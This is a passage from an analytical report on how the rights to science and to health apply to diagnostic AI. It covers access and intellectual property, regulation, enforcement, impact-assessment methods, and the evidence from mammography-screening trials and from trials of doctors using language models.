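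The Committee says states can fund neglected research themselves, or offer rewards that do not depend on later sales. It also says they should balance intellectual property with open access to science, and use the exceptions in TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. One of these is the compulsory licence, by which a government allows someone else to make a patented product without the owner's consent. The Committee describes the right to science as a "mediator" between the right to health and property rights.

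These remedies suit medicines better than software. A patent has to disclose the invention, so a generic manufacturer with a compulsory licence can usually make the drug. Much of the value of a diagnostic model lies in its training data and the numerical settings it learned from that data, which the company can keep as trade secrets. A compulsory licence on the company's patents would not give a competitor access to either. The health service had more bargaining power before it signed the contract, when it could have insisted on a lower price and the freedom to publish tests in return for the photographs. If it kept the right to share the photographs, it could also let a competitor use them to train a rival model.

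Yu, a law professor at Texas A&M University, doubts that General Comment 25 will reliably help people who want wider access. He identifies four ways in which companies could use it to argue for stronger intellectual property:

- The Committee asks states to protect scientific knowledge as well as to spread it, and does not rank the two. A company can argue that there must first be an invention before anyone can share it.
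- Article 15 also protects the moral and material interests of authors, and scientists need an income to be independent.
- The Committee allows limits on the right to science for the sake of other rights, and these could weaken a claim to access.
- It stresses safety and quality, which companies can use as a pretext. Yu recalls that drug companies have tended to lump legitimate generics together with counterfeits.

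The retina company could make the last argument by claiming that independent tests would mislead doctors and endanger patients.

Yu also answers some of these arguments. The human right of authors is narrower than intellectual property law. It is mainly a right to recognition and to an adequate standard of living, so it might protect an engineer who wants credit for her work but would not protect a company's profit margin. He accepts the traditional view that a human right prevails over such a commercial entitlement, but when two human rights conflict, somebody has to balance them. The case for strong patents is also weaker if another way of paying for research would produce the same inventions with less harm to access.

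Yu warns, however, against treating human rights as trump cards. During the pandemic, poorer countries sought a waiver of TRIPS rules for COVID-19 products, and he judges that human rights arguments alone would not have persuaded the wealthy governments that resisted it. The same seems true of diagnostic AI. A ministry that quotes General Comment 25 to a supplier is unlikely to win concessions unless it can also buy from someone else or withhold its data.

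### Ho's proposal for regulators

Ho, a legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, wanted to use the right in regulating medical AI. He starts with IDx-DR, which in April 2018 became the first AI diagnostic system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to detect diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and China classify medical devices by risk and examine the riskier ones before sale. This works for a device that stays the same, but software that keeps learning may later behave differently from the version the regulator approved.

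By the time Ho wrote, the FDA had proposed that manufacturers file a plan in advance describing the changes they expected in the software and how they would control the risks. Manufacturers would then monitor the software's performance in use and report back. Ho welcomed this shift from a single inspection to supervision throughout a product's life, but objected that the closer collaboration between regulators and manufacturers still left out patients and health workers.

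Ho proposed regulatory networks that would include them. Members would contribute to what he calls a "common fund of knowledges", which would combine scientific evidence, legal expertise and the experience of people who use the devices. They would try to foresee problems as well as respond to them. In the retina example, a nurse might notice that an update had started to reject photographs of patients with cataracts. She could report it through the network long before the pattern showed up in the company's periodic figures. Ho meant the networks to complement classification by risk.

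The nurse's report would clearly be useful, but regulators may not need the right to science to obtain it, since they could set up a reporting system on grounds of safety alone. Ho argues that the right obliges regulators to create inclusive networks, which is more than the Committee asks for when it recommends participatory policy-making "as far as possible". His main example also fits poorly, because the United States has not ratified the Covenant and so the FDA has no obligations under Article 15. He doesn't say who would choose the networks' members or what would happen if patients and manufacturers disagreed.

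Henry Greely, an American law professor, raised a broader objection in a paper on neuroscience that Knoppers and Beauvais summarise. He considers the right a poor tool for regulating applications of science, partly because it protects freedom of research but is also supposed to prevent the harms research can cause. For medical AI, a manufacturer and an injured patient could both invoke the right. Ho's proposal gives them a place to argue their cases, but it does not establish whose claim the regulator should favour.

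### Can anyone enforce it?

The Committee maintains in General Comment 25 that the right is enforceable and that victims of violations must have effective remedies. Courts and similar bodies have relied little on the right, as two well-known cases on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) show.

The first is S.C. and G.P. v. Italy, which the Committee itself decided in *Views adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2019). S.C. carried a hereditary bone disorder. In 2009 a private clinic created ten embryos for her and her partner. Only one tested free of the disorder, and its chances of implanting were low. S.C. did not want it transferred to her uterus. The clinic's staff believed that Italian law no longer allowed her to withdraw her consent, and threatened to sue her. She gave in and later miscarried. The couple wanted to donate the other nine embryos to research, but the same law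 prohibited this.

S.C. and her partner argued that the research ban violated the right to science by slowing the search for a cure and by preventing them from taking part in it. Their complaint of March 2017 cited the French and Spanish texts of the UDHR, about three years before the Committee adopted the same argument in its general comment. The Committee found a violation of S.C.'s right to health, alone and together with her right to equality as a woman, because the embryo transfer took place without her valid consent. It also found that the uncertainty over withdrawing consent violated both partners' right to health by restricting their access to IVF. But it declared the complaint about embryo research inadmissible, so it never decided whether the ban violated the right to science.

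Italy's Constitutional Court had come closer to addressing the question in 2016, when it considered the same couple's challenge to the research ban. It recognised a conflict between the right to benefit from science and the rights of the embryo, and held that parliament should resolve it.

The second case, *Artavia Murillo and Others (“In Vitro Fertilization”) v. Costa Rica*, decided by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in 2012, concerned a complete ban on IVF. Costa Rica's constitutional court had imposed the ban in March 2000 to protect embryos' right to life. Couples who could afford it went abroad for treatment. According to the judgment, Andrea Bianchi and Germán Moreno travelled to Colombia for two attempts in 2001 and had twins the following July.

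The judges ruled against Costa Rica under the American Convention on Human Rights, holding that the Convention's protection of life "from conception" does not begin until an embryo has implanted in the womb. *Human Rights To In Vitro Fertilization* (Zegers-Hochschild, Dickens and Dughman-Manzur, 2014) lists the rights violated as private and family life, founding a family, and non-discrimination. *Concurring Opinion of Judge Diego Garcia-Sayán* (Garcia-Sayán, 2012) adds personal integrity. The right to science is on neither list, but the Italian couple still cited the judgment as authority for a right to medical technology. The court did discuss access to such technology, but as a means of exercising the rights to private life and reproductive freedom.

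Both cases were also about bans. A government can lift a ban at little cost, but a patient who cannot get a diagnostic tool usually wants somebody to supply it. Knoppers and Beauvais note that these two kinds of claim may need very different remedies, and that tribunals have had few chances to work them out.

Cancer treatment is a closer parallel to diagnostic AI, because the usual barrier to getting it is price. Zakout argues that courts should enforce the right to science for patients who cannot get new cancer therapies, though she concedes that hardly any court decisions have explicitly recognised the right for that purpose. She looks to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that the right is implicit in other rights. The European Convention on Human Rights, which that court applies, has no article on the benefits of science. When the court considered Italy's embryo law in 2015,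 it treated the matter as one of private life.

A patient would therefore do better to base her claim on the right to health and use General Comment 25 to help define the care she should get. In the retina example, a claim under the right to science itself would probably have the best chance against the clause that forbids hospitals to publish their tests. The Committee says states have a core obligation to end practices that unjustifiably limit access to scientific information. A public health service also agreed to the clause, and removing it would cost the state little compared with buying the model for everyone.

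## How can an assessor tell whether AI has improved the enjoyment of a right?

Published tests show how often a diagnostic tool is right. An assessor also has to find out whether patients are better off than before the tool was introduced, which error rates alone cannot show. In the method that Raso and colleagues developed at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in 2018, the assessor first establishes the baseline and then identifies what AI changes.

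### The two steps

For tuberculosis in one province, the baseline of existing care would include how many people get tested, how long they wait, what they pay and how often the result is wrong. Raso and colleagues also include in the baseline the ways people can hold the existing service to account. A patient's ability to complain to a medical council about a radiologist who missed her tumour would be one example.

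The assessor then looks at what AI changes. An improvement counts as a positive impact even if the field still harms some people. Raso and colleagues think the result depends heavily on whether the old forms of regulation and redress still work. For example, a patient whose tumour the software missed may find that the medical council hears complaints only about doctors.

They name three sources of impact:

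- **Training data.** A model that learned mainly from men's heart traces may miss heart attacks in women.
- **System design.** Developers choose what the system should optimise and which facts it takes into account. If they aim for few false alarms, more disease will slip through.
- **Complex interactions.** Doctors may look less carefully at scans that the software has cleared, or a patient with a clear result may ignore a cough that starts a month later.

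An assessor can examine an AI system's data and design before launch. The system's interactions with its surroundings are harder to foresee, and Raso and colleagues warn that some may go undetected even when the system is running. An assessment made only before launch will therefore miss some of these interactions.

### What they found for diagnostics

In the study's chapter on diagnostics, Raso and colleagues thought AI diagnosis very likely to benefit the right to health, although health was not on the study's summary list of the rights that AI affected most. Their chart, which follows the articles of the UDHR, shows positive effects on the rights to life, work, education and an adequate standard of living, the last of which covers health and medical care. The only negative effect shown is on privacy, because developers need large amounts of sensitive data about characteristics that patients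 often cannot change.

The argument for the positive entries is that better diagnosis makes people healthier, and healthier people can work and study. For the right to life, Raso and colleagues rely on a 2005 ruling of the Supreme Court of Canada, Chaoulli v. Quebec, that inadequate access to medical care can deprive people of that right. All four benefits therefore depend on patients getting treatment after a diagnosis. If they cannot, most of the gain in health is lost, along with the gains in work and schooling that depend on it, so an assessor should not count the four benefits as separate successes.

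The chart has no entry for Article 27, the right to science, although a new diagnostic tool is an obvious benefit of scientific progress. It has no entry for equality either. Discrimination comes up in the chapter only as a possible misuse of data, for example if an insurer refused to cover someone because of her genes. Raso and colleagues do not discuss there whether a tool might work less well for some patients, though their reading list includes an article warning of this. They also mention that medical staff could lose their jobs because of AI, but the chart shows the effect on work as positive. They acknowledge that choosing which rights to include was subjective.

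Raso and colleagues had early and partly anecdotal evidence, and few machine-learning tools were in clinical use in 2018. They cited an image-recognition system that correctly detected cancerous skin lesions 72% of the time, compared with 66% for dermatologists. They also recounted how a system based on IBM's Watson took ten minutes to identify a rare leukaemia after experts had puzzled over the case for months. Their baseline was a study's estimate that 5% of American patients were misdiagnosed each year. None of this evidence showed that AI had helped anyone live longer or return to work, so the positive entries are best read as predictions.

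### Can the health system act on the result?

The two steps do not specify which parts of a health service the assessor should examine. *A Health Rights Impact Assessment Guide for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (Williams, 2020) provides 24 questions for this purpose, covering the law, services, staff, information systems, technology, money and governance. Carmel Williams, a researcher at the University of Essex, intended the questions for use before a project starts, while it can still be changed. She ties each question to principles of the right to health, such as participation, accountability and progressive realization.

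Many of her questions are about things that a developer's accuracy figures don't cover. Will the old service stay open for people the new one cannot reach? Will nurses leave other essential work to run the tool? Who pays after the pilot ends, and has the ministry budgeted for replacements? Will patients be charged? Does the state keep ownership of the data?

Williams adapted the guide from an earlier tool for aid-funded health projects and drew on the World Health Organization's 2019 guideline on digital health. She thought the guideline had useful indicators of some of AI's effects on health systems, but objected that it reduced human rights to a single indicator, equity, and did not include a systematic search for indirect effects on the rest of the health system.

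She mainly argues that an app that diagnoses skin cancer "does nothing to fulfill" the right to health if no suitable treatment is available. This is slightly too strong, since some diagnoses are useful even without a cure. She also maintains that every component of a health system must function well before a service can meet the Committee's four standards. Taken literally, this would mean that almost no new service in a poor country could meet them. The guide is more useful for finding the weakest part of a health system, so that a ministry can fix that part before or when it buys the tool.

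The guide is also limited because Williams sets no thresholds. Many of the questions are about whether somebody has consulted, planned or budgeted, so two assessors could agree on every answer but disagree on whether the project should go ahead. Numbers from a baseline study would give them a firmer basis for debating that decision.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical district of 10,000 people, 200 have a disease that doctors can treat if they find it. Specialists examine 30% of the population, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The ministry then replaces them with an AI tool that nurses use in village clinics. It reaches 90% of the population but is less accurate, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. The district has enough medicine for 100 patients, and a second test confirms each case before treatment. Ill and healthy people are equally likely to be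 tested.

The specialists see 3,000 people, 60 of them ill. They find 54 of the 60 and wrongly flag 147 of the 2,940 healthy people. The AI tool tests 9,000 people, 180 of them ill. It finds 153 of the 180 and wrongly flags 882 of the 8,820 healthy people.

| | Specialists | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Ill people found | 54 | 153 |
| Ill people tested but wrongly reassured | 6 | 27 |
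| Ill people never tested | 140 | 20 |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 147 | 882 |
| Ill people treated | 54 | 100 |
| Ill people found but not treated | 0 | 53 |

Access has improved a great deal. Ninety-nine more people have a correct diagnosis, and the number who get treatment has nearly doubled. But quality has fallen on both measures of accuracy. More than one in four people flagged by the specialists were ill, compared with about one in seven flagged by the tool. The medicine also runs out, so a better tool would not get more people treated until the ministry buys more medicine.

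The number of ill people wrongly told they are well rises from 6 to 27. Eighteen of the 27 are people nobody tested before. They had no diagnosis under the old system either, but they may now ignore symptoms that would have sent them to a hospital. The other nine are among the 60 ill people the specialists used to see, assuming the tool reaches all of them. The specialists would have missed six of those 60, so about three people have lost a diagnosis they would previously have had.

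The ministry could avoid that loss by keeping the specialists for their 3,000 patients and using the tool for the other 6,000 people it can reach. Together they would find 156 cases, wrongly reassure 24 people and raise 735 false alarms, which is better on all three counts than using the tool alone. This would cost more, because the district would pay for both. An assessor who compared only specialists with AI would miss this option.

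Williams's questions about the rest of the health system matter most for the second test. The tool flags 1,035 people, and the laboratory would have to test about 680 of them, in random order, to find 100 who are ill. Suppose the laboratory can run only 300 tests. That was enough to test all 201 people whom the specialists flagged. With the tool, 300 tests would confirm only about 44 cases, so fewer people would get treatment than before, even though the tool had detected almost three times as many cases as the specialists.

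The totals also do not show who was left out. The 1,000 people the tool does not reach probably live furthest from a clinic, and they may be poorer and more often ill than everyone else. If the disease were twice as common among them as in the whole district, 40 ill people would go untested instead of 20. The totals also do not show whether the tool is less accurate for one group of patients than for another, which would raise the question of discrimination.

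### Present care or the care people are owed?

The example compares the tool with the care that people have now. This is the correct comparison for judging whether they enjoy the right to health more fully than before, but it makes any tool look better in a district that the state has neglected, because the improvement seems greater where specialists reach fewer people.

Suppose the ministry could have afforded to train enough nurses to examine 60% of the population as accurately as the specialists do. The nurses would have found 108 cases, wrongly reassured 12 people and raised 294 false alarms, and the district would have used all its medicine. The AI tool finds 45 more cases, but the district treats no more people, and the tool wrongly reassures more than twice as many people and raises three times as many false alarms.

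But the nurses have not been trained, so an assessor who rejected the tool because it fell short of the service they could provide would leave the district with only its specialists, who see three people in ten. She should therefore compare the tool with present care to judge whether patients have gained, and separately with the care they are owed to judge whether the state has met its obligations. The state may have improved people's health by buying the tool and still have done less than the Covenant requires.

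Present care can also change during the assessment. If the specialists were already expanding their coverage and would have reached 40% of the district by the end of the year, they would have found 72 cases without AI. The tool would then have added 81 cases, but an assessor who compared this year with last year would credit it with 99. The assessor could guard against this by comparing the district with similar ones that did not get the tool, or by asking the ministry to introduce it in some districts before others.

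### Promised benefits and measured ones

A ministry usually has to decide before it has any results of its own, so it relies on what the developer promises. Suppose the developer of the tool in the example had promised a sensitivity of 95%. The ministry would have expected 171 cases found and 9 patients wrongly reassured, but the actual figures were 153 and 27. That is about a tenth fewer cases found than promised, and three times as many patients wrongly reassured. An assessor who tracked only the cases found might think the tool had performed almost as promised.

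Independent measurements are scarce. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues at the University of Toronto looked for trials of all 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. According to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices*, they could link only 2.5% to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Only three studies measured outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmission to hospital. Authorisation is no substitute for such measurements, because clearance by the FDA's 510(k) route means that a device is substantially equivalent to existing products, not that it makes patients healthier, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

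The devices may be useful despite these figures. The researchers searched one American trial registry and a database of medical papers, so they may have missed trials registered elsewhere. An assessor also does not need a mortality study of every tool, because the right to health is a right to services and conditions. If earlier research has shown that treating an eye disease early saves people's sight, a reliable count of the people diagnosed and treated in time is good evidence that a tool has contributed to the enjoyment of the right.

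But even basic evidence of accuracy is often missing. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports on an analysis of 903 FDA-cleared AI devices, only 505 of which had clinical performance studies available at the time of clearance. Another analysis, covered by Healthcare Dive, followed 950 devices authorised up to November 2024 and found that 60 were involved in 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, though this does not prove that the lack of testing caused the faults. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which is a good reason to repeat an assessment early.

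### Data that nobody has

Raso and colleagues saw a lack of information as the main limitation of their method. AI was new, and companies treated facts about the design, operation and effects of their systems as commercial secrets. They therefore worked from published sources and drew what they considered reasonable inferences about a whole field, without assessing any single product in detail. They suggested that governments could require or encourage developers to let outside reviewers see their training data and results.

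An assessor can evaluate much of a diagnostic tool's performance without seeing its code if she has good records of how clinics use it. She needs to know which version each clinic was running, what score triggered an alarm, and how many images the software rejected as unreadable. A tool that rejects one image in five may be very accurate on the rest but leave many patients without a result. When a ministry buys the tool, it can include a right to these records in the contract.

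Some of the missing information has never been collected. In the example, the ministry would know about the 153 confirmed cases and the 882 false alarms, because everyone who was flagged had a second test. It would not know about the 27 ill people whom the tool cleared. They make up about one in 295 of the 7,965 people who were told they were well. If the ministry retested 1,000 of those people at random, it would expect to find three or four who were ill, too few to estimate reliably how many the tool had missed.

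This biases the assessment in the tool's favour, since many of the people it failed are harder to count than the people it helped. The assessor could reduce the bias by checking hospital records over the next year or two for people the tool had cleared who were later diagnosed with the disease. She would have to do the same for the specialists' patients, or the tool would look worse than it is because she had examined it more closely.

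### Good works do not offset harm

Suppose that the company behind the tool has also sold patients' records to an insurer without their consent, and argues that the 99 extra diagnoses show it has done far more good than harm. This defence fails under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. According to the commentary on Principle 11, a company may choose to support and promote human rights, but this "does not offset a failure to respect human rights". The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide to interpreting the principles, explains that human rights failures cannot be offset in the way carbon emissions can, so a benefit in one area does not cancel a failure in another.

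The rule makes sense because rights belong to individuals. A woman who loses her insurance because of the sale gets nothing from a stranger's earlier diagnosis, and she never agreed to the exchange. Without the rule, a company could also use charitable projects to justify lower standards elsewhere.

The rule is harder to apply to the tool's own mistakes. In the interpretive guide, an adverse impact occurs when an action "removes or reduces" a person's ability to enjoy her rights. This definition depends on a baseline too, since the assessor has to know what the person could enjoy before. It seems to cover the three or so people who lost a correct diagnosis when the tool replaced the specialists, as well as a newly tested woman who stayed away from hospital because of a false all-clear. But every diagnostic test makes mistakes, and if each one counted as a failure to respect human rights,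 no company could sell a test.

A more workable reading is that a company fails in its responsibility if it does not take reasonable steps to prevent or reduce the errors. It could tell patients that a negative result is not final, publish the tool's error rates and advise ministries not to dismiss specialists who perform better than the tool. Finding 153 cases would not excuse a company for neglecting these precautions, but if it had taken them, it would not be at fault merely because some errors remained. Under the Guiding Principles, the severity of a harm depends on how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. By these criteria, the 27 false reassurances may deserve more urgent attention than the 882 false alarms, because a second test can correct a false alarm within days, whereas a missed disease may become incurable.

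The rule is about companies. A state with a limited health budget cannot avoid weighing one group's needs against another's, and the duties in the Covenant apply to its choices.

A health ministry that buys medical AI needs to know what patients gained from it. The ministry has a duty to fulfil the right to health as well as to protect it, and without that knowledge it cannot tell whether the purchase served that duty. Kernell and Veiberg (2020), in *Phase 3*, part of the Danish Institute for Human Rights' guidance on digital products, give benefits less weight. They allow companies to note positive effects, but say this is not the main purpose of an assessment and must not distract from finding and addressing harms. This advice is sensible for a company assessing itself, which has an obvious motive to emphasise benefits, but it suits a ministry less well.

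Companies have reasons to record benefits too. Under Principle 19, a company linked to a harm through a business partner should consider whether ending the relationship would itself damage people's rights. Suppose the developer learns that the district's clinics are leaking test results. If it withdrew the tool and the specialists came back, 99 fewer people would get a correct diagnosis and 46 fewer would be treated. These figures are a strong reason to repair the clinics' data security before considering withdrawal, if the repair can be done quickly, though they would not excuse the leak.

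A contract can also require a company to deliver benefits. The interpretive guide gives the example of a state contract for water services that requires the company to help fulfil the right to water. Similarly, a ministry contracting for a diagnostic tool could set targets for how many people in each district complete a test and start treatment, and pay part of the fee only if the company meets them. The company would then have to measure the baseline before installing the tool.

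## Does AI improve diagnosis where specialists are already available?

Where patients already see specialists, AI helps only if it finds disease that the specialists miss, raises fewer false alarms than they do, or saves them enough time to see more patients. In the terms of General Comment 14, better detection or fewer false alarms would improve the quality of care, and saving time could improve its availability.

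Researchers used to test diagnostic AI mostly on stored images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) explains the weakness of this method. When software flags an old mammogram that radiologists had cleared, researchers usually don't know whether the woman had cancer, because nobody examined her further at the time. In a working clinic, doctors can call a woman back for further examination if the software flags her mammogram.

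### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace some of the second readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to either the usual double reading or reading with AI. The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the others. The software also marked suspicious areas on higher-scoring mammograms, but radiologists always decided whether to recall a woman for more tests.

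*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing, either before the next round or within two years if that screening was the woman's last scheduled one.

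| | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers (calculated from the published rates) | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists found about one more cancer for every 700 women screened. They recalled almost the same number of healthy women and did 44% fewer readings.

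The fall in readings could make the service more available, since radiologists are scarce in many countries. ScienceBlog reports that several Swedish and Danish programmes have already introduced AI, largely because of staff shortages. But the time saved helps patients only if hospitals use it for other patients. If a hospital cuts radiologists' posts instead, it saves money but the service is no more available than before.

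A health service that gives up most of its second readings also removes a safeguard that patients had. Under the Committee's presumption against backward steps, it should be able to show that patients are not worse off as a result. MASAI is good evidence that women in this programme were not. It is less certain that this holds elsewhere, because the trial took place in one region of one country, with one make of mammography machine and a version of the software that is now more than five years old.

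The trial also raised a question of acceptability, since the right to health includes freedom from medical experimentation without consent. The Swedish ethics authority waived written consent, but invitation letters told the women about the study, and 172 opted out. An opt-out is a weak form of consent because some people never read the letter. It is easier to defend here than for a new drug, since at least one radiologist still read each woman's mammogram.

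### Overdiagnosis

Finding a cancer early helps a woman only if it changes what happens to her. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms in a woman's lifetime, and finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. It differs from a false alarm because the biopsy shows a real cancer. Neither the woman nor her doctor can tell that she did not need the surgery or radiotherapy, and she will probably believe that screening saved her life.

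The risk is greatest with in situ cancer, in which the abnormal cells have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. Only some of these cancers later become invasive. The count of cancers found at screening therefore includes women whom early treatment will save, women who would have done equally well with a later diagnosis, and women who would never have become ill.

Interval cancers are better evidence. Most are found because a woman has noticed something wrong, so a fall in their number would suggest that screening had caught harmful cancers in time. A fall in deaths would be better still, but detecting one takes many years and a very large trial.

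In MASAI, the interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ranges from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they did. They did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. Fewer interval cancers in the AI group were large (38 compared with 48) or of types with a poorer prognosis (43 compared with 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

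A trial randomly assigned women to two groups of almost equal size, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening than radiologists without it, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards in the AI group. In total, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the 65 additional cancers would probably have surfaced in the other group after the follow-up ended. Others may be overdiagnosed, and chance may explain some of the difference.

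The rise in sensitivity does not settle the matter, because every additional cancer that radiologists find at screening raises it, even a harmless one. Sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that they found at screening. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, the 76 extra cancers found at screening would alone have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to about 78%.

The types of cancer detected offer some reassurance about overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless, and 12 of the 21 extra in situ duct cancers were high-grade. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, interprets the results as suggesting a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This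 may well be right, but the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning.

Earlier research showed that mammography screening reduces deaths from breast cancer, but it concerned cancers that radiologists could find without AI. The additional cancers found with AI may be less dangerous on average, so finding them may not reduce deaths further. If the software did find cancers early, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at the next screening round.

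The MASAI results therefore support the claim that the tool improves quality, by making screening more sensitive without increasing false alarms, and that it could improve availability. They are weaker evidence that it improves women's health. Prince and colleagues argue that patients can claim access to good AI tools under the right to health, but only to tools whose use "significantly improves patient healthcare outcomes". MASAI is the best trial of diagnostic AI in a well-staffed system, but it is not yet conclusive by that standard.

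### Everyday use in Germany

The German PRAIM study (Eisemann et al., January 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. The software, made by the German company Vara, labelled images as normal if they looked clearly unsuspicious and showed an alert when a radiologist cleared an image it had scored as highly suspicious.

Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, so this was not a randomized trial. Some used the viewer for the images labelled normal and then switched back to their old software for the others, partly because the old software made it easier to enlarge all the views at once. The comparison group therefore contained more of the suspicious cases, and the researchers had to abandon their original analysis plan and correct for the imbalance statistically.

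After the correction, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. Before the correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the reported gain depends on the statistical model. The researchers checked the model in several ways and got similar results. Random assignment would still have been more convincing, especially because Vara employees were among the authors.

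Overdiagnosis is also a greater concern here than in MASAI. Detection of in situ cancer rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, accounting for more than half of the total gain. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say it will take two to three years of follow-up to show how much the extra detection matters. They still call for urgent efforts to put AI into screening guidelines, which was premature on this evidence alone.

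PRAIM is more useful as evidence that AI can work safely in ordinary practice. The 119 radiologists used machines from five manufacturers, and screening quality did not fall. The software's alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses that the radiologists would otherwise have missed. The radiologists also found 20 cancers in images that the software had labelled normal.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the software labelled normal. Detection would still have been about 17% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had less than half as many images to read. But 20 women whose cancers radiologists were able to find would have been wrongly told they were clear, which matters to a health service thinking of letting software clear mammograms by itself. The Swedish arrangement, in which one radiologist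 still reads the low-risk images, saves less time but would give such women a chance of a correct diagnosis.

### Doctors using language models

Language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are programs trained on large amounts of text. A doctor can describe a case to one and get a list of possible diagnoses, so these models could help with diseases that do not show up on a scan. However, nearly all the trials have scored doctors' answers to written cases, so no patient's care depended on the result.

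In the first well-known trial, from 2024, access to GPT-4 helped doctors surprisingly little. According to Sánchez, 50 doctors worked through complex cases, and those with access to the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources. The model scored 92% on its own.

Sánchez calls this the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but there are newer ones, and their results conflict. *From Tool to Teammate*, a June 2025 trial of 70 clinicians, organised the collaboration more carefully. The clinician and the AI system assessed each case separately, and the system then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which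 was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who worked with it.

The ALLIANCE trial of 2026 had a less favourable result. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that 82 doctors at seven hospitals diagnosed difficult cases in rheumatology, the treatment of joint and autoimmune diseases, using either a certified diagnostic system called Prof. Valmed or ordinary search tools. The share of cases in which the doctor's first choice was correct rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary search. Without a comparison group, the trial would have seemed to show that AI improved accuracy by 11 percentage points, a gain that doctors also achieved with ordinary search.

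The doctors using AI were much faster, though, taking 94 seconds per case instead of 206. Yesil Science, a health-technology site, dismisses this as speeding up "confident mistakes". That seems unfair, because a doctor who is equally accurate in half the time can see more patients or spend longer with each one. If the saving also occurred with real patients, it would improve the availability of care but not its quality. The trial's researchers did warn that overconfidence and too much reliance on the AI could cause harm when the system is wrong.

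Pooling the studies gives a small positive effect. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) summarises a review by Tretow and colleagues of 42 studies published up to June 2026. On average, language models improved doctors' accuracy by 0.22 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical doctor with AI would do better than about 59% of doctors without it. An earlier version of the review, described in Feuerriegel's *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2025), found an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations across 15 studies. The estimate hardly changed as the number of studies nearly tripled, although the models had improved a great deal. Most of the studies took place in simulated settings, and the effect varied between specialties and models.

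It is unclear why doctors benefit so little from models that often outperform them. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, which examines doctors' chat logs from two randomized trials, reports that no way of entering the case was associated with higher scores, not even pasting in the whole text. This counts against the otherwise plausible explanation that doctors type in only part of the case. Sánchez suggests that the kind of task matters, though nobody has tested this directly. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram at a glance, whereas checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

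Doctors can also follow a model when it is wrong. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI worked on six cases. Some received advice with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no planted errors. The training did not prevent the problem. It may have helped a little, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

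If AI alone does at least as well as doctors with AI, a health service might ask what the doctor adds. The question has become more pressing with systems such as Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which chooses questions and tests step by step as it works through a case. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), it also selected tests with a lower estimated cost. This would help with economic accessibility if patients or ministries paid less as a result.

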